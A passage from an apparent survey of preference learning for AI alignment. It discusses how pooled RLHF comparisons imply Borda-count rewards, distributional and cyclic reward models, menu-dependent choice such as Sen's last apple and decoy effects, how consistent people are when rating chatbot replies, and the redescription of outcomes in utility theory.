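where p(a, c) is the share of raters who pick a over c, and both sums run over all options c. (The option itself counts as one half on each side.) In words, the model must predict as many wins for a as a really has. The right-hand side is a's Borda count, multiplied by the number of options. The left-hand side increases with r(a), and it is the same function of the reward for every option. So an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any value.

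A case from the same paper shows what can follow. Three groups of raters assign these utilities to three options:

| Share of raters | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda points per 100 raters | 120 | 130 | 50 |

Most raters prefer a to b, most prefer a to c, and a has by far the highest mean utility. But 40% of raters rank a last and none rank b last, so b scores the most points and gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that raters will pick b over a about 54% of the time, but they actually pick a over b 60% of the time. If the designers had left c out of the comparisons, a would have received the highest reward.

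The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If 11 of the 60 raters in the first group falsely mark c above b, then b drops to 119 points and their favourite wins with 120. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies which rules people can't manipulate in this way. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and follows her ranking.

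Hidden context is harmless if it adds the same kind of random noise to the utility of every option, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by mean utility. The Pell Grant case fails this condition because the value of hearing about the grant varies far more between students than the value of most other advice. When the condition fails, even a better algorithm can't always recover the ranking by mean utility. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3. B is better than A on average in the first population and worse in the second, but it wins exactly half its comparisons with A in both.

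Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that mean utility is always the better target. The Borda count gives extreme utilities less weight, which hurts the low-income students but also limits what a small group with extreme preferences can impose on everyone else.

### How much pooling can cost

Unlike the raters in these examples, real raters make mistakes, and, as with Maya, how often they make them is evidence of how strongly they prefer one option. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether this information overcomes the problem with pooled data. They assume that each user follows her own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a shared β. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

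Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5 and about 2.5% of users value option a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other users value a at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The first group chooses a almost every time, while the much larger second group chooses against it only slightly more often than chance. These effects cancel, so every option wins half its comparisons against every other. Yet a has an average utility of about 0.025, and the others have just under 0.01. An algorithm can't identify a from any amount of such data, so it has to guess, and it will usually pick an option whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.5.

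For β = 5, RLHF without the KL penalty does worse than this in the worst case, though its distortion is at most about 6.4. Limiting how far the chatbot may move from its starting policy can make the loss grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a population choosing among three replies, a, b and c. Most people value c highly, a slightly and b not at all, while a tiny minority values only b. Raters nearly always compare a or b with c. Because of the minority, b does slightly better than a against c, so the reward model ranks b above a. This does no harm if the chatbot can give c. But if it almost never produced c before training and can't move far, it has to choose between a and b, and it chooses b, which almost nobody wants. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can get when raters compare replies from the starting chatbot, so this result may not apply to a developer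 who collects comparisons that way.

Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward function, keeps the worst-case loss of average utility to the unavoidable minimum. It searches for a mixture of replies that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture the chatbot is allowed to produce. For the same β = 5, the best achievable average utility is at most about 2.5 times what this method achieves, whatever the population and however the designers pick the pairs.

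These are all worst cases, so they don't show how much the users of an actual chatbot lose from pooling. The loss should depend on how much people disagree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* cites a 2025 result by Ali Shirali and co-authors that pooled RLHF differs from a method based on the average of individual choice probabilities by a variance term, which reflects how widely preferences are spread. The same paper lists methods that fit different groups or users separately, or that protect the group a chatbot serves worst. These methods need some way to tell users apart, which a single anonymous comparison from each user doesn't provide.

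### Learning a range of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest remedy, which is to detect disagreement even if nobody recorded its cause. In distributional preference learning, the reward model outputs a distribution of utilities for each reply. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

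where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, which they call categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utilities. A wide distribution suggests that the reply's value depends on something the model can't see.

They tested both on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, using data that didn't identify which half a comparison came from. Then they collected 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get a chatbot to break its rules. One reply in each pair was safe and the other complied with the prompt. The table shows how often each reward model scored the compliant reply higher, and how often it agreed with the helpfulness labels on ordinary prompts.

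| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the jailbroken reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

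Scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution penalises replies that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. With the categorical version, this roughly halved the jailbreak rate but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points compared with the standard model. Using the distributions without this scoring didn't help. The method also detected that the two kinds of labels had been mixed. In the normal version, the replies explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

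The experimenters had to create part of the hidden context themselves. In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could predict from the prompt which standard applied. The experimenters therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human raters, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time. A defender of ordinary reward models could fairly reply that prompts often contain the relevant context.

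The method also can't recover information that the comparisons lack. In the 60–40 example, the normal version would still give A the higher mean, since two normal distributions produce a 60% win rate for A only if A's mean is higher. Scoring by the worst 1% makes sense when the danger is a harmful reply, but it is the designer's choice about how to treat disagreement and can't be derived from the data.

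### Preferences that go round in a circle

Pooling can also produce preferences that no reward function fits. Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each rater's preferences are transitive, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same reward and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair.

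Zhang and colleagues replace the single number with a vector. In the simplest version, each reply is a point on a circle and tends to beat any reply less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three evenly spaced replies each beat the next one anticlockwise about 70% of the time. With more dimensions, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

On four sets of cyclic comparisons built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings, the vector model predicted the preferences with 100% accuracy, while the Bradley–Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. That gap was almost guaranteed, because any ranking of three replies gets at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle wrong. RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, is a more informative test because it wasn't designed around cycles. The vector model raised the average score on RewardBench from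 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one.

Chatbots trained on the vector model had a higher win rate than those trained on Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons, with GPT-4-turbo as judge. But they also wrote longer replies, and after a correction for length they did worse in 10 of the 12.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a further weakness in the vector model. Suppose a fourth reply is better than all three in the cycle. On the circle there is nowhere to put it, because three evenly spaced points never all lie within the same half turn. Extra dimensions make room, but for any fixed number of them some cycle leaves no room for a better reply. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two models together:

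score(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + a cyclic term.

The reward represents overall quality, and the vectors represent cyclic preferences. This combination beat both earlier models on a newer version of RewardBench, with a gain of 1.23% for one small base model. The reported length-corrected win rates of chatbots trained with it were also better, at up to 44.75%.

These gains are some evidence that a single scale fails to capture something in the pooled data. They are weaker evidence against the scalar claim, which is about one person's values, because pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every rater has a complete and transitive ranking. To test the scalar claim, researchers would have to look for cycles in individual raters' judgments.

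### What a mark expresses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rater's mark usually expresses a judgement that one reply is better of its kind, rather than the personal preference assumed so far. A wine judge can give first prize to a bottle she wouldn't take home, because her job is to judge it as an example of its type. Similarly, developers ask raters which reply follows the instructions better, or which is less harmful, and give them guidelines for deciding.

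Siththaranjan and colleagues based their prompts for GPT-3.5 on the instructions to Anthropic's human raters, so the prompts give some idea of what these guidelines contain. The rater is supposed to check facts, give no credit for made-up statistics, and expect the sort of help a friend or an expert would give. A rater who enjoys a confidently stated fabrication is still supposed to mark it down. When judging harmlessness, the rater is supposed to count helping a user rob a bank as harmful, however much the user wants the help.

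If marks are judgements of this kind, pooling is easier to defend, because combining the marks of several raters who apply the same standard should reduce the error. It also matters less that comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. If the question is which reply is more accurate, a rater who cares ten times as much as the others should not get ten times the weight.

The defence requires the raters' errors to be independent, and often they won't be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of annotators who mostly fail to notice anti-semitic tropes or demeaning images. Adding more of the same annotators reproduces the error, so the researchers suggest choosing annotators from the people a harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. The defence also requires the designers to ask the right question. If designers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes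 copyrighted stories, most may say yes. The answers may show what users would enjoy, but they are a poor guide to whether the chatbot should write the stories, because the question leaves out the copyright holders.

On this reading, the success of RLHF is only weak evidence that people have context-free utility functions. A reward model can predict which replies raters will call helpful without describing what any rater wants from life, or even from her own conversations with a chatbot.

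## When the same person chooses differently in different contexts

Fitting one utility function to many of a person's choices assumes that their ranking of the options stayed the same throughout, but sometimes it clearly changed. A man who drinks coffee at breakfast wants beer at a barbecue, and a shopper buys the more expensive of two printers because the shop has put a third, worse one next to it. Only some of these changes contradict a utility function, and whether they do is a separate question from whether the person made a mistake.

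### Four kinds of context

A person's choice can depend on the state of the world, their role, how the options are worded, or which other options are available.

Choices that depend on the state of the world pose the smallest problem for a context-free utility function. Someone who takes an umbrella only when it rains always prefers being dry to being wet, and the weather only changes what she has to carry to stay dry. A reward function can also fit a coffee drinker whose tastes change with the hour, if the designer includes the hour in the state.

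People seem to recognise this kind of dependence easily. *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark for when a chatbot should use a preference it has on record. Two annotators each judged 400 situations from it. They marked the user's preference as still valid in every one, and they agreed 99.25% of the time on whether it applied there. Chatbots may be worse at this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past questions, one written with access to facts about them and one without. When the chatbot was told to use those facts where relevant, people preferred the answer with access 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time. When it was told to use the facts whenever possible, the gap widened to 34.6% against 49.3%.

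A person's role is harder to accommodate. A manager whose nephew applies for a job may prefer one candidate as a manager and another as an uncle, so no single utility function over who gets the job fits both preferences. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a joke that a person may make about her own family but not about a friend's. Roles can also affect how annotators rate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which annotators who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it better norms. A designer can add the role to the state, as she can the hour, but this has drawbacks.

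Choices that change with the wording or the menu of options conflict most directly with a utility function, because the number it gives an option can't depend on how that option is described or what else is available. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known wording effect, in which people choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. The facts are the same, and hardly anyone would defend choosing differently because of the wording. But people sometimes have good reasons for letting the other options on the menu affect their choice.

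### The last apple

The economists' rule against menu dependence is contraction consistency, or property α. If a person chooses x from a menu, she must still choose x after some of the other options disappear. With C(S) for the set of options she chooses from menu S, the rule is

if x ∈ C(T) and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(S).

If a person maximises a utility function, the option they choose from a long menu is also the one they choose from any shorter menu that includes it, because it still has the highest utility.

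The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, described someone who sensibly breaks the rule. A fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple left in it. She would enjoy the apple but doesn't want to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Write n for taking nothing, a for this apple and b for the other one. Her choices are

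C({n, a}) = {n} and C({n, a, b}) = {a}.

A utility function fits the first choice only if u(n) > u(a), and the second only if u(a) > u(n). No utility function can satisfy both conditions, whatever value it assigns to b.

Allowing for mistakes doesn't help. Suppose a guest follows her rule nine times in ten, taking an apple when there are two and leaving it when there is only one, and a learner sees both situations equally often. If the learner assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 and values the apples equally, its best fit assigns each apple a utility 0.35 lower than taking nothing. It then predicts a 41% chance that she takes the last apple and a 41% chance that she leaves both when there are two. The true figure is 10% in each case, so the fitted model makes her seem far less consistent than she is.

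Good manners can completely explain why a person chooses differently in different contexts. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), Sen answers yes and concludes that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

A menu can also carry information. In an example that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957, a diner orders chicken when the only other dish is steak, but orders steak when the menu also has frog's legs. He always ranks well-cooked steak first, chicken second and badly cooked steak last. He takes the frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen, so he expects the steak to be well cooked. The guest, by contrast, learns nothing about her apple from seeing a second one.

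### Red buses and blue buses

Property α restricts which option a person picks, while a related condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, restricts how often she picks it. Under this condition, the odds of picking x rather than y must be the same on every menu that contains both. (Some economists also use this name for property α, and Kenneth Arrow used it for a condition on group rankings.) Boltzmann choice meets the condition, as the tea and coffee example showed, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace this to an axiom that Luce proposed.

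The standard counterexample is a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds an identical service with blue buses. She doesn't care about colour, so we would expect her to keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. Under Boltzmann choice, however, the car and the red bus must remain equally likely, and the blue bus is as good as the red one, so each gets a third. Her predicted share of driving therefore falls from 50% to 33%, and would fall to 9% with ten colours of bus.

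In this case the model of randomness is wrong, and a single utility function may still describe her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention random-utility models, in which each option's utility gets a random nudge and the person picks the option with the highest total. If both buses always get the same nudge, she still chooses the car half the time.

Preference learning has the same weakness because, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the Bradley–Terry model came into RLHF as a special case of Luce's rule. Pairwise comparisons can hide the problem. If the commuter is evenly split between the car and either bus, and between the two buses, equal rewards fit all three comparisons. But if the blue bus costs 10p more, she might pick red over blue 99% of the time and still choose each bus over the car about half the time. Bradley–Terry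 can't fit this, because the comparisons with the car imply that the two buses have nearly equal rewards. Two almost identical chatbot replies, one with a spelling mistake, could cause the same problem when each is compared with a different kind of reply.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a pre-registered experiment, found a similar pattern in an AI decision model. On one set of questions, adding a paraphrase of an existing option changed the model's top choice in 15% of cases, compared with 5–6% for other added options. An added option that resembled the wrong answer mostly took probability from that answer.

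### Decoys and constructed preferences

With people, adding an option can instead make a similar one more popular. Suppose printer X costs £100 and prints 30 pages a minute, while printer Y costs £60 and prints 20. The shop then adds printer Z, which costs £110 and prints 28. Z is slower and more expensive than X, but faster than Y. In 1982, Joel Huber and co-authors reported that decoys like Z make people more likely to choose X, which is known as the attraction effect. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the related compromise effect. If the shop instead adds a printer that costs £160 and prints 45 pages a minute, more people choose X because it is now the middle option.

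One explanation is that people compare options one attribute at a time. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that the attraction effect can arise if choices depend on how the options rank on each attribute. A simple version uses the Borda count again, with a person's criteria in place of the raters. A printer scores one point for each rival it beats on speed and one for each it beats on price. X and Y tie at one point each, but when Z is added, X has three points and Y has two.

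Later studies suggest the decoy effect is narrower than it first seemed. In 2014, Shane Frederick and co-authors found that it appeared when numbers described every attribute, but usually not when people saw a photograph or tasted the product. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce it clearly worked. Decoy experiments are therefore decent evidence that some choices break property α, but they give little reason to think that most everyday choices do.

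If a shopper has full specifications for X and Y and switches to X because of Z, she has probably made a mistake. But if she knows little about printers, she may infer from Z that £100 is a fair price for that speed, and then she resembles the diner. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) allows for this second reading, since in one type of model it discusses, the decoy provides information in favour of X. It also cites experiments in which the decoy still works when people can see it but can't choose it.

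Preferences can also change with the task. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one, and separately to price each one. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 people put the higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. These reversals persisted in 1979 when David Grether and Charles Plott, who had expected them to disappear, repeated the experiment with real money. A learner that combined comparisons and ratings from one of these people would receive contradictory data about a single reward.

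Slovic later argued that people often have no existing ranking of their options, and construct one when asked from whatever seems relevant at the time. It is hard to think of any reason to respect some of the resulting preferences, such as one based on an item's position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned its position when explaining why.

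### How steady are judgements of AI answers?

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons between them. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. (A change to "about the same" counts as a disagreement, so someone guessing would score below 50%.)

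This inconsistency is weaker evidence against a fixed utility function than it looks. Leaving ties aside, someone who picks the better answer 80% of the time will make the same choice twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Boltzmann choice also implies that close calls flip more often, as they did here. Random variation is compatible with context-free utility, so evidence against context-free utility has to show that choices vary with something in the context.

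Much of the evidence from Ghafouri and colleagues doesn't separate non-attitudes, where a person has no view to report, from constructed preferences. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the items were identical. One person had rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues class 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. But they distinguish the two largely by whether the content gives anyone a basis for a view, so their finding that greetings produced only non-attitudes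 was almost guaranteed.

Narrower questions may produce steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how alike pairs of chatbot replies were in form, in meaning and overall. They rated some pairs again much later, with the replies in reverse order, and no repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. Because the annotators were judging similarity rather than preference, this is clearer evidence that people can apply a defined standard consistently than that their preferences are stable.

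To study the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is. They picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by at most 15 points in 70.8%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Since nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, we can't tell how much of this variation comes from the wording and how much would have occurred even with identical prompts.

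Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how the wording of a question affected people's choices between paths that a vehicle took through a simple grid game. They asked some participants which path they preferred, others which had better immediate outcomes, and others which reflected better decision-making. With nine people per group, the questions about outcomes and decision-making both moved answers slightly in the expected direction, but only the outcome question had a statistically significant effect. In a follow-up game with an element of chance and ten people per group, neither question had a significant effect of the kind intended. Even a large effect wouldn't have shown that people were confused, because someone who understands both questions can reasonably answer them differently. As the researchers point out, winning the lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket is a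 poor decision.

Wu tested whether people notice a change in their own recorded judgement. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of the pairs, the page where they justified their choice showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, close to the 87% in an earlier experiment with photographs of faces. Some invented reasons for preferring the wrong reply. However, nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, and Wu cites measurements of pupil size that also suggest some people notice without saying so. The experiment shows that people will defend a choice they didn't make, but not that they would choose differently if asked again.

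The recent evidence on changes in the comparison set is mostly about machines. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges are sensitive to which replies they see together. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates RLHF and finds that adding a third option made the trained policy switch from nearly always giving B to nearly always giving R. This switch is an effect of pooling, like the change of winner in the Borda example.

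### The same record from the guest and the shopper

Suppose a shopper buys printer Y when the shop has only X and Y, and X when it also has the decoy. Write n for Y, a for X and b for the decoy:

C({n, a}) = {n} and C({n, a, b}) = {a}.

This record is identical to the guest's. A learner that has only these records must treat the two people alike, although one is being polite and the other may be falling for a sales trick.

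Repeating the observations won't show why the chooser's choices differ, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Both records fit a chooser who cares about what she leaves for others and makes no mistakes, but they also fit one who cares only about the item she takes and makes mistakes when there are extra options.

The designer has to decide which menu-dependent choices are errors and which reflect reasons, because treating them all alike leads to mistakes. If she treats them all as errors and takes what the guest chose when there were two apples as the true preference, her robot will hand the guest the last apple. If she treats them all as reflecting reasons, a shopping assistant will learn that customers want X more when Z is in view, and will always display Z to satisfy them.

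Ghafouri and colleagues propose consistency tests because they hold that a genuine preference should stay the same under equivalent conditions. They accept that some variation reflects legitimate considerations, but want to exclude variation that depends on surface wording or order. We can easily agree that showing a chatbot reply on the left is equivalent to showing it on the right. But a test that treated one apple and two apples as equivalent would mark the guest as unreliable. Someone must therefore decide which differences matter before applying the test, as Sen's example shows.

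Filtering out inconsistent people also changes the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering produces better reward models. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent.

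Offering people new sets of options can help narrow down why their choices change with context. A guest who takes an apple when there are two, but leaves the last one for others, will take nothing if one of the two is made of wax. A shopper, by contrast, can be swayed by a decoy even when nobody can choose it. A learner could use such experiments to find out that the guest responds to what others can have and the shopper to what she can see. Someone would still have to judge that only the guest has a good reason to choose differently.

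Asking people why they chose differently may not reveal the reason. The guest could explain why she left the apple, and she would stand by her explanation. But the people who compared stockings also gave explanations, and some of Wu's participants gave reasons for choosing replies they had actually turned down a moment earlier.

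## Adding the context to the utility function

The guest takes an apple when there are two but leaves the last one. Defenders of utility functions say we described her options too broadly, because "taking an apple" covers both taking the last apple, which is rude, and taking one of two, which isn't. If taking one of two apples has a utility of 2, taking nothing 1 and taking the last apple 0, a single utility function fits both her choices.

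The utility function can also be written as U(x, c), the utility of option x in context c, where c can include the menu, the hour or the person's role. Hiring his nephew can then have one utility for a man when he acts as a manager and another when he acts as an uncle. This is equivalent to including the context in the outcome, because "x in context c" is a fuller description of an outcome.

The guest would describe her choice this way herself, and the standard theory allows for it. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) points out that Savage required the description of each state of the world to leave out nothing relevant. By that standard, "an apple" is an incomplete description of an outcome.

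Russell takes the idea furthest in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a whole future life in enough detail, and then judging whether one life is better or they are equally good. Each film already includes the dinner party, the other guests and the number of apples. On this view, a person's ranking of whole lives could stay the same, as the context claim requires, even though her preferences about apples change with the company, the hour and the job she is doing.

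But nobody chooses between whole lives. A learner has to infer a person's ranking of lives from choices about things like apples and jobs, and it can't do that without information about which details of a life matter.

### How finely to divide outcomes

The philosopher John Broome invented a man called Maurice to show why this is hard. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, but he has a reason for each.

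We can make Maurice's circular preferences transitive by splitting "home" into two options. He likes staying at home without being a coward best, then Rome, then mountaineering, and he likes staying at home as a coward least.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives a less sympathetic example. Herb buys shares and wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Adding the alternative to the description of each outcome can turn any cycle into a ranking. It works for Herb as it did for Maurice: he ranks "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" first, then Renault, then Volkswagen, then "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen".

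In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome used this result against the view, which he traced to David Hume, that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are, such as intransitive ones. If people may redescribe their options however they like, transitivity no longer rules out any combination of preferences between the options they actually face.

Redescription also creates comparisons between options that can never be offered together. Maurice's new ranking puts "home, when the alternative is Rome" above mountaineering. But if he has to choose between home and mountaineering, the alternative to home is no longer Rome, so no choice he makes could confirm that part of the ranking.

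Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. A difference in cowardice counts under this rule, but the mere presence of Volkswagen on the list does not.

### The triviality argument

Critics can turn Broome's worry into an argument against U(x, c) as a model of what people value:

1. If the context can include anything, some U(x, c) fits any behaviour at all.
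2. A function that would have fitted any behaviour predicts nothing about new contexts.
3. We therefore need limits on which differences between contexts count, and utility theory does not supply them.

The claim that any behaviour fits takes one line of algebra. Let p(a | c) be the probability that a person picks option a in context c, and suppose it is never zero. Now set

U(a, c) = log p(a | c).

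If the utility of action a in context c is log p(a | c), then under Boltzmann choice with β = 1 the probability of a is proportional to exp(log p(a | c)), which is p(a | c). The model therefore reproduces a person's behaviour exactly, even if she decides by rolling dice. For a guest who leaves the last apple nine times in ten, leaving it has utility ln 0.9, or about −0.11, and taking it has utility ln 0.1, or about −2.30. These utilities are only her choice frequencies on a log scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a cruder version for whole sequences of actions. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence explains it perfectly.

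However, the result depends on what c may contain. If c records only a person's role, the model still implies that, within one role, adding a second apple doesn't change the odds of taking the first apple rather than nothing, and the guest's behaviour would refute that.

Whether a U(x, c) predicts anything also depends on how it is restricted. The logarithm formula gives the guest's utilities for one apple and for two. It gives none for three apples or for a last pear, and any numbers we chose for those cases would fit the data equally well. A more restricted model could assign 1 to a piece of fruit and 0 to taking nothing, and subtract 2 for taking the last piece of anything. This model fits the same two choices, and it also predicts that she will take one of three apples and leave the last pear. If she takes the pear, the model is wrong. The charge of emptiness therefore applies to an unrestricted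 function of options and contexts, but a defender can accept this and propose a restricted one.

Restrictions also keep the amount of data manageable. With ten options there are 45 pairs to compare. If ten yes-or-no features of the context might each matter, in any combination, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts and 46,080 comparisons. At a minute each, one person would need 768 hours. If we assume her preferences are transitive, sorting ten options takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, or 22,528 across all contexts. Assuming that each feature adds a fixed amount to the utility of each option reduces the work much further, because the designer then has to estimate at most 110 numbers, a base utility and ten adjustments for each option. But that assumption could easily be false, since being at work and being asked about a relative may have a large combined effect on her preferences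 even if each has little effect alone.

The restrictions can't come from the axioms of utility theory, because those apply only after someone has listed the outcomes. Broome's principle does settle what belongs on the list, but only by relying on a judgement about what is worth caring about. Filipović doubts that we can apply it without arguing in a circle. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To know whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we have to know whether it makes staying at home worse, and for that we have to know whether he can reasonably care about feeling silly. If his feelings are enough to make the outcome different, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat should be enough too. Filipović would rather give up redescription and accept that transitivity is required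 in only some kinds of decision.

In 1996 James Dreier tried to find a test that relies only on the person's own preferences. We ask Maurice about the impossible comparison. If he would rather stay at home with Rome as the alternative than go mountaineering, he does care about what he is turning down. If he just hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, he is irrational. Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but a trip to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. A question about home and mountains misses this, because Rome is the option whose value changes for her. The interviewer must already know which comparison matters or ask about all of them.

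Edelman and colleagues find the same gap in economics. Some economists exclude choices that people make under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction, but the theory of preference doesn't specify which conditions are ancillary or which questions to ask. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher would ask about keeping promises under pressure, but she would think of this only if she already knew what integrity is.

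The limits have to come from outside utility theory, but that doesn't make a utility function the wrong form for the answer. A defender can take the limits from psychology, ethics or common sense and use U(x, c) to record the result. Critics who prefer to talk of norms also have to decide which situations count as alike. But the existence of a fitting U(x, c) isn't evidence that people have utility functions, since one would exist whatever people did.

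### When the context is the past

Sometimes the relevant context is in the past. For example, giving a friend £20 is a repayment rather than a present if they lent you the money earlier. Researchers call a reward Markov if it depends only on the current state and action.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One is to walk across a grid always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when the state is the walker's square. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains a short proof that no reward makes only the four straight walks optimal. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then left and up are both best moves on every square. A walker who goes left on some squares and up on others therefore does equally well, although she keeps changing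 direction.

These cases aren't especially rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and defined each task as a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every condition, some tasks had no Markov reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. This complicates the evidence about context, because a person may be pursuing the same task in two cities even if a learning algorithm fits a different reward to her behaviour in each. The form of the reward function can force the difference.

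Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a defender has to assume. They start with preferences over whole histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between them. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u on histories, and the reward for taking a step t after a history h can be the difference the step makes:

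r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

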